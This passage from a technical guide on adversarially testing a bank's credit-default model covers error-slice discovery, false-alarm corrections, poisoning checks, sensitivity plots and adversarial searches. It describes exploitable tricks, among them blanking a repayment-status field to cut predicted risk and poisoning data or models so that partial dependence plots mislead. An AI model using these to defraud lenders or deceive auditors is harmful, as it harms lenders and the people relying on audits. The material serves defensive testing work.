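Here e_S and e are the average errors in the slice and overall, n_S and n are the corresponding numbers of customers, and w sets how much error counts compared with size. Slices that score above zero are candidates. The search is fast because adding a condition can't increase a slice's number of customers or its total error, so the program can often discard a slice together with all the narrower slices inside it.

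With the 25% cutoff, the constrained model misclassified 21.8% of the 9,054 test customers. Suppose it misclassifies 45% of the customers in each of two invented slices, one of 600 customers and one of 300. With w = 0.95, the larger slice scores 0.31 and the smaller one −0.45. Raising w to 0.99 increases the smaller slice's score to 0.76. Data scientists who want to improve average accuracy can reasonably ignore small slices, but security testers should set w high, since an attacker needs only one group that the model often gets wrong.

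The credit data have named columns, so any combination of conditions on them describes a group. Images have no such columns, so a search has to find both the failures and words to describe them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict readable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then base their answer on those concepts. It finds the concepts whose correction would most change the wrong answers, then groups the misclassified images by their scores on those concepts.

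They tested it on four sets of images with known error slices. The table gives Precision@10. This metric takes the discovered slice that best matches a known slice, and measures the share of its ten most typical images that belong to the known slice. The figures are for models that learned the concepts and the final answer together.

| Images | CB-SLICE | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
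| Birds on land or water | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The method also found a slice that nobody had planted, in which the model read a right-hand 3 as a 2. Slices like this don't count in the table, which measures only whether a method recovers failures the researchers already knew about. The method requires a concept bottleneck model and concept labels, and may do worse if the labels are noisy or incomplete.

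*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaknesses in object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image. A language model suggests descriptions of possible failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the description if errors become more common as the fit improves. Its Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2, which searches combinations of short tags. Suggestions from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 alone and those drawn from the images scored 0.21, but using both scored highest.

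Three experienced researchers defined the benchmark's slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them, which is good evidence that the slices are real failures. However, Zhang and colleagues then replaced the detectors' answers with the correct ones everywhere outside those slices. This removed the stray errors that fit no pattern, which a tester also has to deal with in practice.

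Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. On the bird images, an older method called Domino scored a perfect 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues'. Konforti's team rebuilt the validation images because the official set breaks the link between bird and background found in the training images, which reveals information about the slices. Neither study used tabular customer data, so the bank can't assume similar success rates.

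There is less evidence on whether discovered slices help people understand a model. In a 2023 user study, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people slices from two algorithms and asked where an object detector underperformed. The slices helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but participants struggled to turn a set of images into a correct description.

### Slices that appear by chance

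If the testers divide each of the 23 inputs into ten bins, they have 230 slices with one condition. Each of the 253 pairs of inputs has 100 combinations of bins, so there are 25,300 slices with two conditions. Even if the model were equally accurate everywhere, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,265 of those slices. With three conditions, there would be 1,771,000 slices and about 88,550 false alarms. The real numbers would be somewhat lower, because inputs such as sex don't have ten values.

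Size limits remove many of these. An average pair contains about 90 of the test customers, of whom about 20 defaulted, so most pairs fall short of the plan's minimum of 50 defaulters. Before looking at the results, the testers can also write a short list of slices based on what an attacker could control. With 40 slices, they should expect two false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a shorter list of slices can also be better. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% were relevant to a known failure. Their own method produced 102, of which 74% were relevant, and found more of the known failures. Someone investigating every slice would examine about 2,350 irrelevant ones from HiBug2 and 27 from the new method. The comparison may favor the new method, because the language model that judged relevance had also suggested the failures.

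For a larger search, the testers can lower the significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000002 for 25,300 pairs. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses moderate problems. A slice of 90 customers would need an error rate of about 42% to be flagged, compared with 29% for a single test.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices that the testers keep. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable share q, and find the largest k for which

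p_k ≤ kq / m

They keep the first k slices. If q is 10% and 100 slices pass, about 10 are probably false. A version of Zhang and colleagues' method remained stable under this correction.

Finally, the testers should check the surviving slices on customers not included in the search. If all 1,265 false alarms from the uncorrected search went through to a second 5% test, about 63 would pass again, so the second test needs a correction too. Testing on new customers also gives a fairer estimate of how bad each slice is, because the worst slices in a search tend to owe some of their errors to chance, and their error rates usually fall on fresh data.

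Testers can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real difference. Hall describes the constrained model's errors as roughly similar for men and women. But the model missed 34.5% of the men who defaulted and 42.7% of the women who did, a difference of nearly four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. As with repayment status, some difference is expected, because fewer women defaulted (20.9%, compared with 23.5% of men). The average raw residual for each sex would show whether the model also misjudges the risk of either group.

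### Looking for signs of tampering

Data poisoning may show up as unusually favourable predictions for insiders, as well as odd residuals. Hall's O'Reilly article suggests looking for such predictions by running the model on employees, consultants and contractors, a check it calls "self-reflection". The residual notebook adds a narrower check on people who received credit and didn't repay. Hall doesn't report any attacks caught with these checks.

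Residuals calculated from altered data tend to be better at catching failed poisoning attacks than successful ones, because a model that has learned from the false records predicts them well. Suppose an insider defaulted but changed the record to "repaid", and the model learned to give such people a 5% risk of default. The log-loss would be 3.00 with the true outcome, but with the false one it is 0.05, which puts the record among the model's best predictions. If the false record has little effect on the model, which still predicts an 80% risk, the log-loss is 1.61 and the record stands out.

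Outcomes from a separate source, such as the debt-collection ledger, would restore the large residuals. Favourable predictions are harder to interpret. None of the credit model's 23 inputs identifies employees, so the model gives an employee and an outsider with identical records the same prediction. An insider would have to train it to predict lower risk for some combination of inputs that insiders share. Employees' predicted risks may also be lower simply because they have steady jobs and pay on time.

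The testers can allow for this by training a second model on outcomes they trust and comparing the two. Suppose the deployed model gives 40 employees an average risk of 14% and the second model gives them 31%, while the two models' averages for other customers differ by less than 1 percentage point. Steady jobs wouldn't explain the gap, because both models use the same inputs. The testers should then check who edited the training records. They will need permission for the comparison, since it links staff files to private bank accounts.

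### Errors that the outcomes don't reveal

Hall and Burt note that residuals are difficult to use in live monitoring because outcomes arrive late, although testers can always calculate them when they train a model. The credit data record default in the following month, so a residual is available after about four weeks. By then, the broker in the bank's plan, with one request a week for each of 20 accounts, would have sent 80 requests. If the bank measured default over a year, the broker would have finished all 240 requests long before the first residual was available.

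A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a lender had screened the 9,054 test customers with the credit model and a 30% cutoff, it would have refused 1,937 of them, including 860 who in fact repaid. Those 860 errors would be missing from its data. Every accepted customer would have a predicted risk below 30%, so the log-loss would be at most 0.36 for those who repaid and at least 1.20 for those who defaulted. All the large residuals would belong to defaulters, and an analyst might conclude that the model was too lenient when it was also refusing hundreds of good customers.

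The lender can learn about these errors by accepting a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Accepting one in 50 would add about 39 customers, of whom about 22 would default. The defaults would cost the lender money and the sample would still be small, but data from other lenders who accepted similar people can help.

Even for the bank in the example, whose refused customers keep their cards, the outcomes show only what those customers did with the old limit. Residuals can't show whether any of them would have defaulted with a higher one.

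Residuals can also miss attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery can find only failures that the data cover well enough. If five of the test customers had used the NT$20,000 payment trick and defaulted, each with a log-loss of 3, they would contribute less than 0.002 to the average log-loss of 0.426. If nobody had used it, the residuals would not show the weakness, and the testers would have to create the altered payments themselves.

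## Measuring how predictions respond to each input

Sensitivity analysis lets the bank's testers see how the model would treat records that nobody has submitted yet. Its methods differ mainly in how they average the changes in prediction, which affects whether they reveal a weakness that helps only a few customers.

### Partial dependence and ICE curves

To calculate partial dependence for the latest repayment status, PAY_0, the testers give every customer the same status, keep the other 22 inputs as they are, and average the predictions. They repeat this for each status:

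PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, xᵢ)

Here f is the model, v is the chosen status, n is the number of customers and xᵢ stands for customer i's other inputs. An ICE curve shows the same predictions for one customer, before any averaging:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, xᵢ)

The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves (*Peeking Inside the Black Box*, 2013), so testers who save the individual predictions can plot both without extra queries.

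PAY_0 has 12 possible values, from −2 to 9, and the testers should also try leaving it blank. Running all 13 versions of each of the 9,054 test customers would take 117,702 predictions, more than twice the plan's budget for run C. A random sample of 500 customers needs only 6,500 predictions and gives each average prediction a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Hall warns that an outsider who can query the model and see its probabilities can draw the same curves and use them to plan an attack.

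### What the credit model does with PAY_0

Hall calculated partial dependence for the constrained model on the test customers. The last two columns are explained below.

| PAY_0 | Average predicted risk | Average log-loss, customers who repaid | Average log-loss, customers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 16.5% | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −2 | 16.5% | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −1 (paid on time) | 17.5% | 0.172 | 1.523 |
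| 0 | 17.6% | 0.173 | 1.520 |
| 1 month late | 26.1% | 0.280 | 1.136 |
| 2 months late | 55.7% | 0.809 | 0.484 |
| 3 or more months late | 55.7% | 0.809 | 0.484 |

When the recorded payment delay rises from one month to two, the average predicted risk jumps from 26.1% to 55.7%, crossing the bank's 30% cutoff. This may be justified, because test customers who were two months late defaulted more than twice as often as those who were one month late. It is still a possible vulnerability, because changing the record by one month could change the bank's decision. A customer might get the lower status by timing a small payment or disputing the record, and a dishonest employee could edit it.

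Above two months, the curve is flat, so this input would barely change the predicted risk of a customer who went from two months behind to eight. But Hall notes that few real customers are more than two months behind. The monotonic constraints stop the predicted risk from falling there, and so few examples gave the trees little basis for raising it. The flat line may therefore only reflect a lack of data. If 20 customers had a particular status and 70% of them defaulted, the standard error of that rate would be about 10 percentage points, too large to show whether they were riskier than customers two months behind. Hall suggests passing customers who are more than two months behind to a human case worker.

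Missing values are more worrying. A blank PAY_0 gives an average predicted risk of 16.5%, the same as the most favourable status (−2) and slightly lower than for customers who paid on time. The training data had no missing values, so the model could not learn how to treat them, and the trees apparently send a blank down the same branches as −2. Replacing "two months late" with a blank would lower the average predicted risk by 39 percentage points, so an attacker who can't falsify the status may only need to delete it. A fault in the bank's data feed could have the same effect on thousands of late payers. The testers should send some blanks through the complete system, since other software may reject them or fill them in before they reach the model.

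Hall also drew ICE curves for 11 customers, spread evenly from the lowest predicted risk to the highest. With PAY_0 set to −2, their predicted risks ranged from 0.2% to 78.5%, so the riskiest customer would be refused whatever their latest status. The curves had a similar shape to the average, and Hall concluded that the average was trustworthy and that strong interactions with other inputs were unlikely. Eleven customers out of 9,054 are too few to establish this. The customer at the 90th percentile of predicted risk had the largest swing, so that customer was a useful starting point for searches over several inputs.

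### Residuals of partial dependence

The log-loss columns in the table show what Hall calls the residuals of partial dependence. As before, the notebook sets PAY_0 to the same value for everyone, but it then compares each new prediction with whether the customer defaulted. It averages the log-loss separately for customers who repaid and those who defaulted. With PAY_0 set to 2, the average loss for those who repaid is 0.809, five times the loss at −2. Hall took this as evidence that the model overemphasises PAY_0.

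Hall mentions but doesn't resolve the problem that the changed inputs are still paired with the original outcomes. Most of the customers who repaid were not two months late, and more of them would have defaulted if they had been.

Even a perfect model would produce this pattern. Suppose the true risk of default is 12% for customers with a status of 0 and 71% for those with a status of 2 (two months late), and a model predicts exactly these risks. The log-loss for a customer with a status of 0 who repaid is 0.13. If the tester changes the status to 2 and keeps the outcome, the loss rises to 1.24, although the model has made no mistake. The average raw residual of customers who were actually late is a better test.

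The calculation does make sense for tampering. If someone falsifies a record, the input changes but the customer doesn't, so the old outcome still applies. The last column then estimates the average loss for defaulters if all their statuses were deleted. It would be 1.58, the same as if the model had given each of them a 21% risk of default. If they were all recorded as two months late, the equivalent risk would be 62%.

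### Interactions that averages hide

Suppose a model's output is x₁ multiplied by x₂, and the two inputs are independent with a mean of zero. If a tester sets x₁ to 3 for every record, the average output is 3 times the average of x₂, which is zero. The same happens for any other value of x₁, so its partial dependence curve is flat, and so is the curve for x₂. The ICE curves for x₁ do show its effect, because each is a straight line whose slope is that record's value of x₂. Some rise and others fall, so they cancel out when averaged.

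Variance-based indices, or Sobol indices, express this as two numbers for each input:

First-order: Sⱼ = Var(E[f | xⱼ]) / Var(f)

Total: Tⱼ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xⱼ)] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variation in predictions that an input explains by itself. The total index also includes every interaction the input takes part in. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) explains that a total index far above the first-order index is a sign of strong interactions.

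In the example, the average output is zero whatever the value of x₁, so S₁ = 0. For the total index, let both inputs have a variance of 1, so their product also has a variance of 1. With x₂ fixed, the output varies only through x₁ and has a variance of x₂². The average of x₂² is 1, so T₁ = 1. By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1. The total indices add up to 2 because both include the same interaction.

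Opposite effects can't cancel in the bank's constrained model, because the ICE curves for an input can only move in the same direction. But the average can still hide a large effect on a small group. If adding NT$20,000 to a payment lowered predicted risk by 40 percentage points for 2% of customers and left it unchanged for the rest, the partial dependence curve would fall by only 0.8 percentage points.

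To estimate the indices, the testers draw two random sets of N customers, A and B. For each input, they copy the records in A but replace that one input with its value from the matching record in B. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use a formula for the total index that needs only the squared changes in prediction:

Tⱼ = ½ × average of (prediction for mixed record − prediction for original record in A)² / Var(f)

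To estimate the first-order index, the testers compare the predictions for the mixed records with those for the records in B, which share only input j with the mixed records. The more closely the predictions agree, the higher the index. With N pairs of customers and d inputs, the whole design takes N(d + 2) predictions, or 12,500 for 500 pairs and 23 inputs.

An input with a small total index can still be unsafe. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and swapping an input changes the prediction by 40 points for 1% of customers and not at all for the others. The input's total index is only 2%, but an attacker among that 1% could exploit it.

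### Records that could not exist

Standard Sobol indices assume that the inputs are independent. Partial dependence also combines values as if they were, but in the credit data they clearly aren't. At least three-quarters of the customers had an August status of 0 or lower. If those codes mean that nothing was overdue, none of these customers could have been two months late in September, yet the 55.7% average for that status includes all of them.

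*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy as inputs. Testing the effect of pregnancy by changing it independently of sex would involve predictions for pregnant men. The model has no data on such cases, so it has to extrapolate, and the result may depend more on the type of model than on what it learned.

They tested this using a known formula with ten inputs, the first five of which had equal effects. They measured each input's importance by shuffling its values among the records and seeing how much the error increased. When all the inputs were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. A linear model still ranked the inputs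 correctly. The misleading rankings therefore came from using a flexible model with correlated inputs, as the bank does.

Security testers shouldn't discard every impossible record. If the bank's system accepts a request from someone who was on time in August and two months late in September, an attacker can submit one. Testers should keep separate results for realistic records and for unrealistic ones that the system accepts.

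One way to stay close to real records is to make only small changes. Testers can approximate the gradient for one customer as

[f(xⱼ + h) − f(xⱼ)] / h

where h is a small step. This takes 24 predictions for all 23 inputs. The credit model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its testers should set h to a change that an attacker could make, such as NT$20,000. Hooker and Mentch also warn that gradients can miss a threshold that lies away from the observed data, even if crossing it would change the prediction a great deal.

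Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up small changes to cover an input's whole range. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced the method to avoid the extrapolation in partial dependence plots. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 intervals based on quantiles, so that each contains a similar number of records.
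2. For the customers in each interval, predict once with the input at the upper edge and once at the lower edge, and average the differences.
3. Add up these averages, starting from the lowest interval.
4. Shift the whole curve so that its average is zero.

As a formula,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ)] − c

where the first sum covers the intervals up to v, the second covers the nₖ customers in interval k, zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the interval's edges, and c is the shift in step 4.

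If each interval for PAY_0 ends at a whole number, the step from 1 to 2 uses only customers who were two months late. It compares their predictions with those they would get if recorded as one month late, which is the change a late payer would want to make. ALE compares each customer with an altered copy of the same customer, which avoids mixing the effects of September's and August's payment status. Averaging the predictions of real customers at each status would be simpler, but it would mix these effects because customers who are two months late in September tend to have been late in August too.

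ALE also has limits. It still averages effects, so if the prediction were x₁ multiplied by x₂, both curves would be flat. The total change from −2 to 2 adds up effects on different groups of customers, so it isn't what any one customer would gain. Above 2, each step would depend on a handful of customers. ALE would not have revealed the problem with missing values, because a blank has no position on the scale.

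### Ranking correlated inputs

Researchers have recently tried to rank inputs without using impossible records, but the rankings can mislead a security tester in a different way. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to a normal scale, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle only the part that the others can't predict, and convert back. In a linear regression with interactions that predicted Boston house prices, the most important input under ordinary shuffling was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. Under their method, its score fell to 0.72. The effect on a random forest was much smaller.

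SHAP had the same problem with that regression. To explain the price of a house worth $8,800, it used predictions as low as minus $1 million. This is another reason to check SHAP values by altering real records.

An attacker cares about how much changing an input moves the prediction, but the restricted scores measure what the input contributes beyond the others. Borgonovo and colleagues also used Hooker and Mentch's formula, where the correct scores are known. Raising the correlation between the first two inputs from 0 to 0.9 lowered the correct restricted score of each from 0.167 to 0.033, although their effects in the formula stayed the same. An attacker who can change one without the other still gets its full effect. Zhu and Apley make a similar objection, and add that low scores are especially misleading if people can later control correlated inputs separately, as attackers do.

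Zhu and Apley's own measure adds up local effects along many separate paths through the data, without averaging them first, and then takes the variance of the resulting curves. This accounts for interactions without requiring predictions far from the data. In their tests, its rankings were close to those from shuffling and Shapley values when the model extrapolated well and more reliable when it didn't, and it took much less computation. Borgonovo and colleagues tried a different measure based on ALE, which squares the change within each interval. Its ranking was far from the correct one, and its values depend on how finely the tester divides the range.

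### Spending the query budget

The costs below are for 500 customers, or 500 pairs for Sobol indices, except for the gradient.

| Method | Predictions | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen change to one input | 1,000 | Testing a specific trick, such as adding NT$20,000 to a payment |
| Gradient for one customer, 23 inputs | 24 | Smooth models; rarely useful for trees |
| ICE and partial dependence, 13 values of one input | 6,500 | Finding thresholds, odd treatment of blanks, and the customers who gain most |
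| ALE for one input | 1,000 | Ordered inputs that are strongly correlated with others |
| First-order and total Sobol indices, 23 inputs | 12,500 | Checking for interactions when predictions are cheap |

ALE needs the same number of predictions however many intervals it uses. More intervals give a finer curve, but each step is then estimated from fewer customers.

Calculating Sobol indices would use 12,500 of the plan's 15,000 predictions, leaving enough for five altered versions of each refused customer instead of 30. This isn't worthwhile when the testers already know which inputs a customer can change. They would learn more from each refused customer's ICE curves for those inputs, because the plan's failure criterion depends on the number of individual approvals and ICE curves show which customers would cross the cutoff.

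### Plots that someone has manipulated

A model's developer may have reasons to make an input look harmless. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, altered models so that their partial dependence plots were misleading while most predictions for real people stayed the same. They trained a detector to recognise unrealistic combinations of inputs, much like the one used to fool LIME and SHAP. The altered model gives its original prediction for realistic records and a made-up one for the rest:

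a(x) = (1 − c(x)) f(x) + c(x) g(x)

Here c(x) is 1 if the detector classifies the record as unrealistic and 0 if not, f is the original model, and g supplies the made-up prediction. For each point on the plot, the developer chooses g so that the average prediction equals the value they want to show. Suppose the original model's average prediction for realistic records is 30%, the developer wants the plot to show 22%, and the detector flags 40% of the records. The made-up prediction must then be (0.22 − 0.6 × 0.30) / 0.4 = 10%.

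Xin and colleagues used this to flatten the plots for driver's age and vehicle value in a model of French car insurance claims, and for age and race in a model of reoffending trained on the COMPAS data. The inputs don't have to be strongly correlated. In a simulation with six inputs and correlations of only 0.3, they aimed to make an influential input look irrelevant and an irrelevant one look influential. The altered model kept 92.09% of the original predictions on realistic data, and the plots broadly followed the intended false shapes, with some curvature.

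ICE curves can expose the trick because the made-up predictions cause odd jumps, but in the COMPAS example this worked only when the plot showed every curve. Curves marking the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed much less, so a small selection like Hall's 11 customers might not be enough. A made-up prediction can also fall outside the possible range. If the realistic records in the example above averaged 50% instead of 30%, the formula would require a predicted risk of −20%.

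Changing the data used to draw the plot can also change its shape, without any change to the model. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) did this with a genetic algorithm in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*. The algorithm makes many copies of a dataset, adds small random changes, swaps columns between copies, and keeps the copies whose plots are closest to the desired shape. It never changes the input shown in the plot. For neural networks, they also used a faster gradient-based method.

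Researchers made a heart disease model's predicted outcome appear to rise with age in one version and fall with age in another. Each version changed only two other inputs, and the changes were hard to spot. The average distance between the original and altered distributions was 0.027 for the rising version and 0.021 for the falling one, where 0 means identical.

More complex models were generally easier to misrepresent. When Baniecki and colleagues looked for the largest distortion they could produce on the heart data, the mean squared change for gradient-boosted models rose from 1 millionth with 10 trees to 321 millionths with 320 trees. Even with 320 trees, the distortion was modest, with a typical shift of about 1.8 percentage points. Random forests, however, became harder to distort with more trees.

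Both attacks rely on limits to the auditor's access. Xin and colleagues assume that the auditor can't read the model's code, and Baniecki and colleagues assume that the auditor can't access the original data. In run C, the bank's testers can remove both limits by reading the deployed code, taking customer records directly from the source system and drawing the plots themselves.

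## Searching for inputs that produce wrong or exploitable predictions

An adversarial search changes inputs to reach a chosen outcome, such as getting a refused customer approved, whereas sensitivity analysis changes them to measure their effect. The tester needs a starting record, a list of inputs to change, limits on the changes, and a rule for choosing what to try next. That rule largely determines how many queries the search takes.

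### Grid search around one customer

A grid search tries every combination of a few values:

1. Choose a customer and d inputs to change.
2. List k values for each of those inputs.
3. Build a record for every combination, leaving the other inputs alone.
4. Send the records to the model and sort them by predicted risk.

This takes kᵈ queries. Trying ten values for each of four inputs takes 10,000 queries for one customer, which is two-thirds of the bank's allowance for sensitivity analysis. Trying ten values for each of the 23 inputs would take 10²³.

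Hall ran this search on customer 18421, whose ICE curve had the largest swing of the 11. She was 24, had a credit limit of NT$40,000, was two months late in September and later defaulted. The model predicted a 59.5% risk of default. Hall varied her September repayment status (PAY_0), July repayment status (PAY_3) and two latest payments, because these inputs had the most extreme SHAP values. The lowest prediction the search found was 2.7%.

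At least three records tied for that result. One has a status of −2.2 in both months, a latest payment of NT$634,199 and an earlier one of NT$735,360. Hall's code extends each range by 10% at both ends and tries ten evenly spaced values, so none of the statuses it tests (−2.2, −0.99, 0.22 and so on up to 8.69) exists. This probably matters little, because trees place their thresholds between values seen in training, so −2.2 should follow the same branches as −2.

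The payments are a bigger problem. Apart from zero, the smallest value the search tried for the latest payment was NT$105,700, more than two and a half times the customer's credit limit. Half of all customers paid NT$2,100 or less. The search therefore skipped every realistic nonzero payment, including the extra NT$20,000 in the bank's plan.

Most of the 10,000 queries were also unnecessary. Because of the monotonic constraints, the lowest prediction on the grid must occur where both statuses are lowest and both payments are highest, so one query finds it. Blanks need separate queries because the constraints don't rank them against other values. Trying each of the four inputs both blank and at the value that gives the lowest prediction takes 2⁴ = 16 queries.

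For a model without such constraints, an alternative that needs fewer queries is to try changing each input on its own, keep the best change, and repeat with the remaining inputs. With four inputs and ten values for each, this takes at most 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100 queries. It can miss an attack that works only when two inputs change together.

Hall also searched over age, education, sex and marital status, again with 10,000 records. The search used ten values for sex, although the data has only two. Trying every whole number within the data's ranges would have covered every real combination in 2 × 7 × 4 × 59 = 3,304 queries. The notebook displays customer 7411 as the starting point, but the code starts from customer 6219, so testers should save the starting record with the results.

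### Which result is the vulnerability

| Change to customer 18421 | Predicted risk | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | |
| PAY_0 set to −1 (paid on time) | 16.3% | Clearing the arrears, or falsifying the bank's record |
| PAY_0 set to −2 or left blank | 15.1% | Falsifying or deleting one field, or a fault in the data feed |
| Best record from the grid search | 2.7% | Falsifying two statuses and reporting two enormous payments |

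Changing PAY_0 alone lowers her predicted risk to 15.1%, which is the more important result because it takes her below the bank's 30% cutoff. The other three changes lower the risk by another 12 percentage points, to 2.7%, but gain the attacker nothing unless the bank also uses the predicted risk to set the size of the new limit.

A blank value is the strongest lead among the possible changes to PAY_0. A customer who clears her arrears may deserve a lower predicted risk, but leaving the field blank lowers her risk by 44 points without giving the bank any information about her finances. The grid search did not include blank values, so the better attack came from the simpler ICE curve.

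The grid suggested to Hall that the effect of PAY_0 depends on the two payments. The ICE curves hadn't revealed this because they couldn't show what happens at payments that none of those 11 customers made. Hall thinks the interaction is probably unrealistic, since the payments involved exceed the credit limit.

Testers can check a suspected interaction with four queries: the original record, each change alone, and both together. Gradient-boosted trees add up their outputs as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the comparison should use that scale. Suppose the original risk is 60%, the first change alone lowers it to 15%, and the second alone lowers it to 50%. If the changes didn't interact, both together would lower it to about 10.5%. A result of 3% would show a strong interaction.

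For each pair of inputs, Hall's plots of the search results show the highest prediction across all values of the other two inputs. This suits a tester looking for ways to get a customer refused. A tester looking for undeserved approvals should plot the lowest prediction instead, because a plot of maximums can hide a combination that sharply lowers the predicted risk.

### Following gradients or replies

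Gradient-based search uses the model's slope to choose the next record:

1. Calculate which small change to the inputs would most increase the model's error.
2. Take a step in that direction.
3. If the total change exceeds the limit, shrink it.
4. Repair any values that break the rules for a valid record.
5. Repeat, usually with smaller steps when progress stops.

Ten steps of gradient search are often enough for a neural network. The credit model's output is flat between jumps, so the same search would never leave its starting point. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats gradient results on XGBoost as a record of normal performance. A tester who overlooked this might report that the model had resisted every attack.

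Query-based search needs only the model's outputs. Dreadnode separates these attacks into those that need scores, such as probabilities, and those that need only decisions. SimBA, a score-based attack, changes one input at a time. ZOO estimates the gradient from how the score changes when an input changes slightly. This works poorly on trees because a small change rarely crosses a threshold, which may be why ZOO changed none of 1,000 predictions from CatBoost, another gradient-boosted tree program, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026).

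In a decision-based attack such as HopSkipJump, the credit model's tester would start with an approved record and use boundary search to bring it closer to the refused customer's. The attack then makes small random changes around that point to estimate which way the boundary runs, moves along it and brings the record closer again. The result is an approved record as close to the refused one as the attack can find.

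Evolutionary search combines and mutates a population of altered records and keeps those that best fool the model with small, valid changes. It works on tree-based models as well as neural networks.

| Search | What the model must return | Typical queries for one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Best value of every input at once | A decision | 1, if the model is monotonic |
| One input at a time, four inputs | A probability | Up to 100 |
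| Gradient, ten steps from each of two starts | Gradients | About 20 gradient calculations |
| Decision-based | A decision | Hundreds or thousands |
| Grid, four inputs | A decision or probability | 10,000 |
| Evolutionary, 100 generations of 100 records | A probability | 10,000 |

How robust a model appears can depend on the attack used to test it. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost models of credit-card fraud and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks rare frauds above honest transactions (1 is perfect). The area averaged 0.774 under Square Attack, a score-based random search, and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The two attacks may not have had the same limit on the size of changes, but a tester who ran only Square Attack would have had little reason to suspect that the models were so vulnerable.

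### A million random rows on one line

A random test may find problems that nobody thought to look for. The tester sets a range for each input, draws values independently, scores the records and inspects the extreme predictions. The test uses one query per record.

Hall tested the credit model on a million random records without missing values and on another million with some values blanked out. The code chooses each input's values in a loop, and inside that loop it resets the random number generator to the same seed. Every input therefore receives the same sequence of random numbers, stretched to fit its own range. If input j has a range from aⱼ to bⱼ, each record has the form

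xⱼ = aⱼ + u(bⱼ − aⱼ)

with the same u, a number between 0 and 1, for all 23 inputs. The printed records confirm this. The position below is how far along its range each value lies.

| Input | Range sampled | First record | Position | Second record | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.67 to 2.66 | 2.52 | 93.0% | 1.30 | 31.6% |
| PAY_0 | −2.66 to 10.64 | 9.70 | 93.0% | 1.55 | 31.6% |
| Credit limit | 6,700 to 1,330,000 | 1,236,861 | 93.0% | 425,360 | 31.6% |
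| Latest payment | 0 to 1,161,824 | 1,080,050 | 93.0% | 367,573 | 31.6% |

The million records lie on a single line, from the record with every input at its minimum to the one with every input at its maximum. Any record that shows a customer two months late has a credit limit of about NT$470,000 and a latest payment of about NT$407,000. No record resembles customer 18421, who was also two months late but had a limit of NT$40,000 and had paid NT$1,326.

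A few coverage checks would have caught the mistake before the model scored anything:

- Print some records and read them. All six repayment statuses in the first record are 9.703894.
- Calculate the correlation between each pair of inputs. For independent draws it should be close to 0, and here it is 1.
- Divide each input's range into ten bins and count how many of the 100 combinations appear for each pair of inputs. A million independent records should fill all 100. These fill 10, and for three inputs they fill 10 of 1,000.
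- Count the records that pass the bank's rules for a valid application. Here none would, because the statuses aren't whole numbers.

Setting the seed once, before the loop, would fix the line but not the ranges. Three-quarters of customers made a latest payment of NT$5,006 or less, but a uniform draw from Hall's range would produce one that small only 0.4% of the time. Testers would do better to start from real records and change a few fields at random, though this can still miss small regions by chance.

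The records with missing values are more varied because the code blanks each cell separately. It blanks about 15% of cells, not the 33% given in the chart label. The lowest prediction, 0.1%, went to a record with all six repayment statuses blank. Another record, also at 0.1%, had one status of 5.7 months late and five blanks. The printed records on either side of it on the line had no blanks and predicted risks of about 50%. These records include absurd payments, so they don't prove that the attack works on real customers, but they support the lead from customer 18421. Blanks can also hurt a customer, since removing two bill amounts from the first record raised its predicted risk from 50% to 70%.

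### Writing down what is feasible

To search only among feasible inputs, the tester has to turn business knowledge into rules that a program can check. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four kinds of rule. The examples are for the credit model.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | A repayment status is a whole number from −2 to 9; sex is 1 or 2 |
| Boundary | A payment can't be negative |
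| Immutability | The customer can't change age, credit limit or statuses already recorded |
| Relationship | September's bill equals August's bill, minus the September payment, plus new charges |

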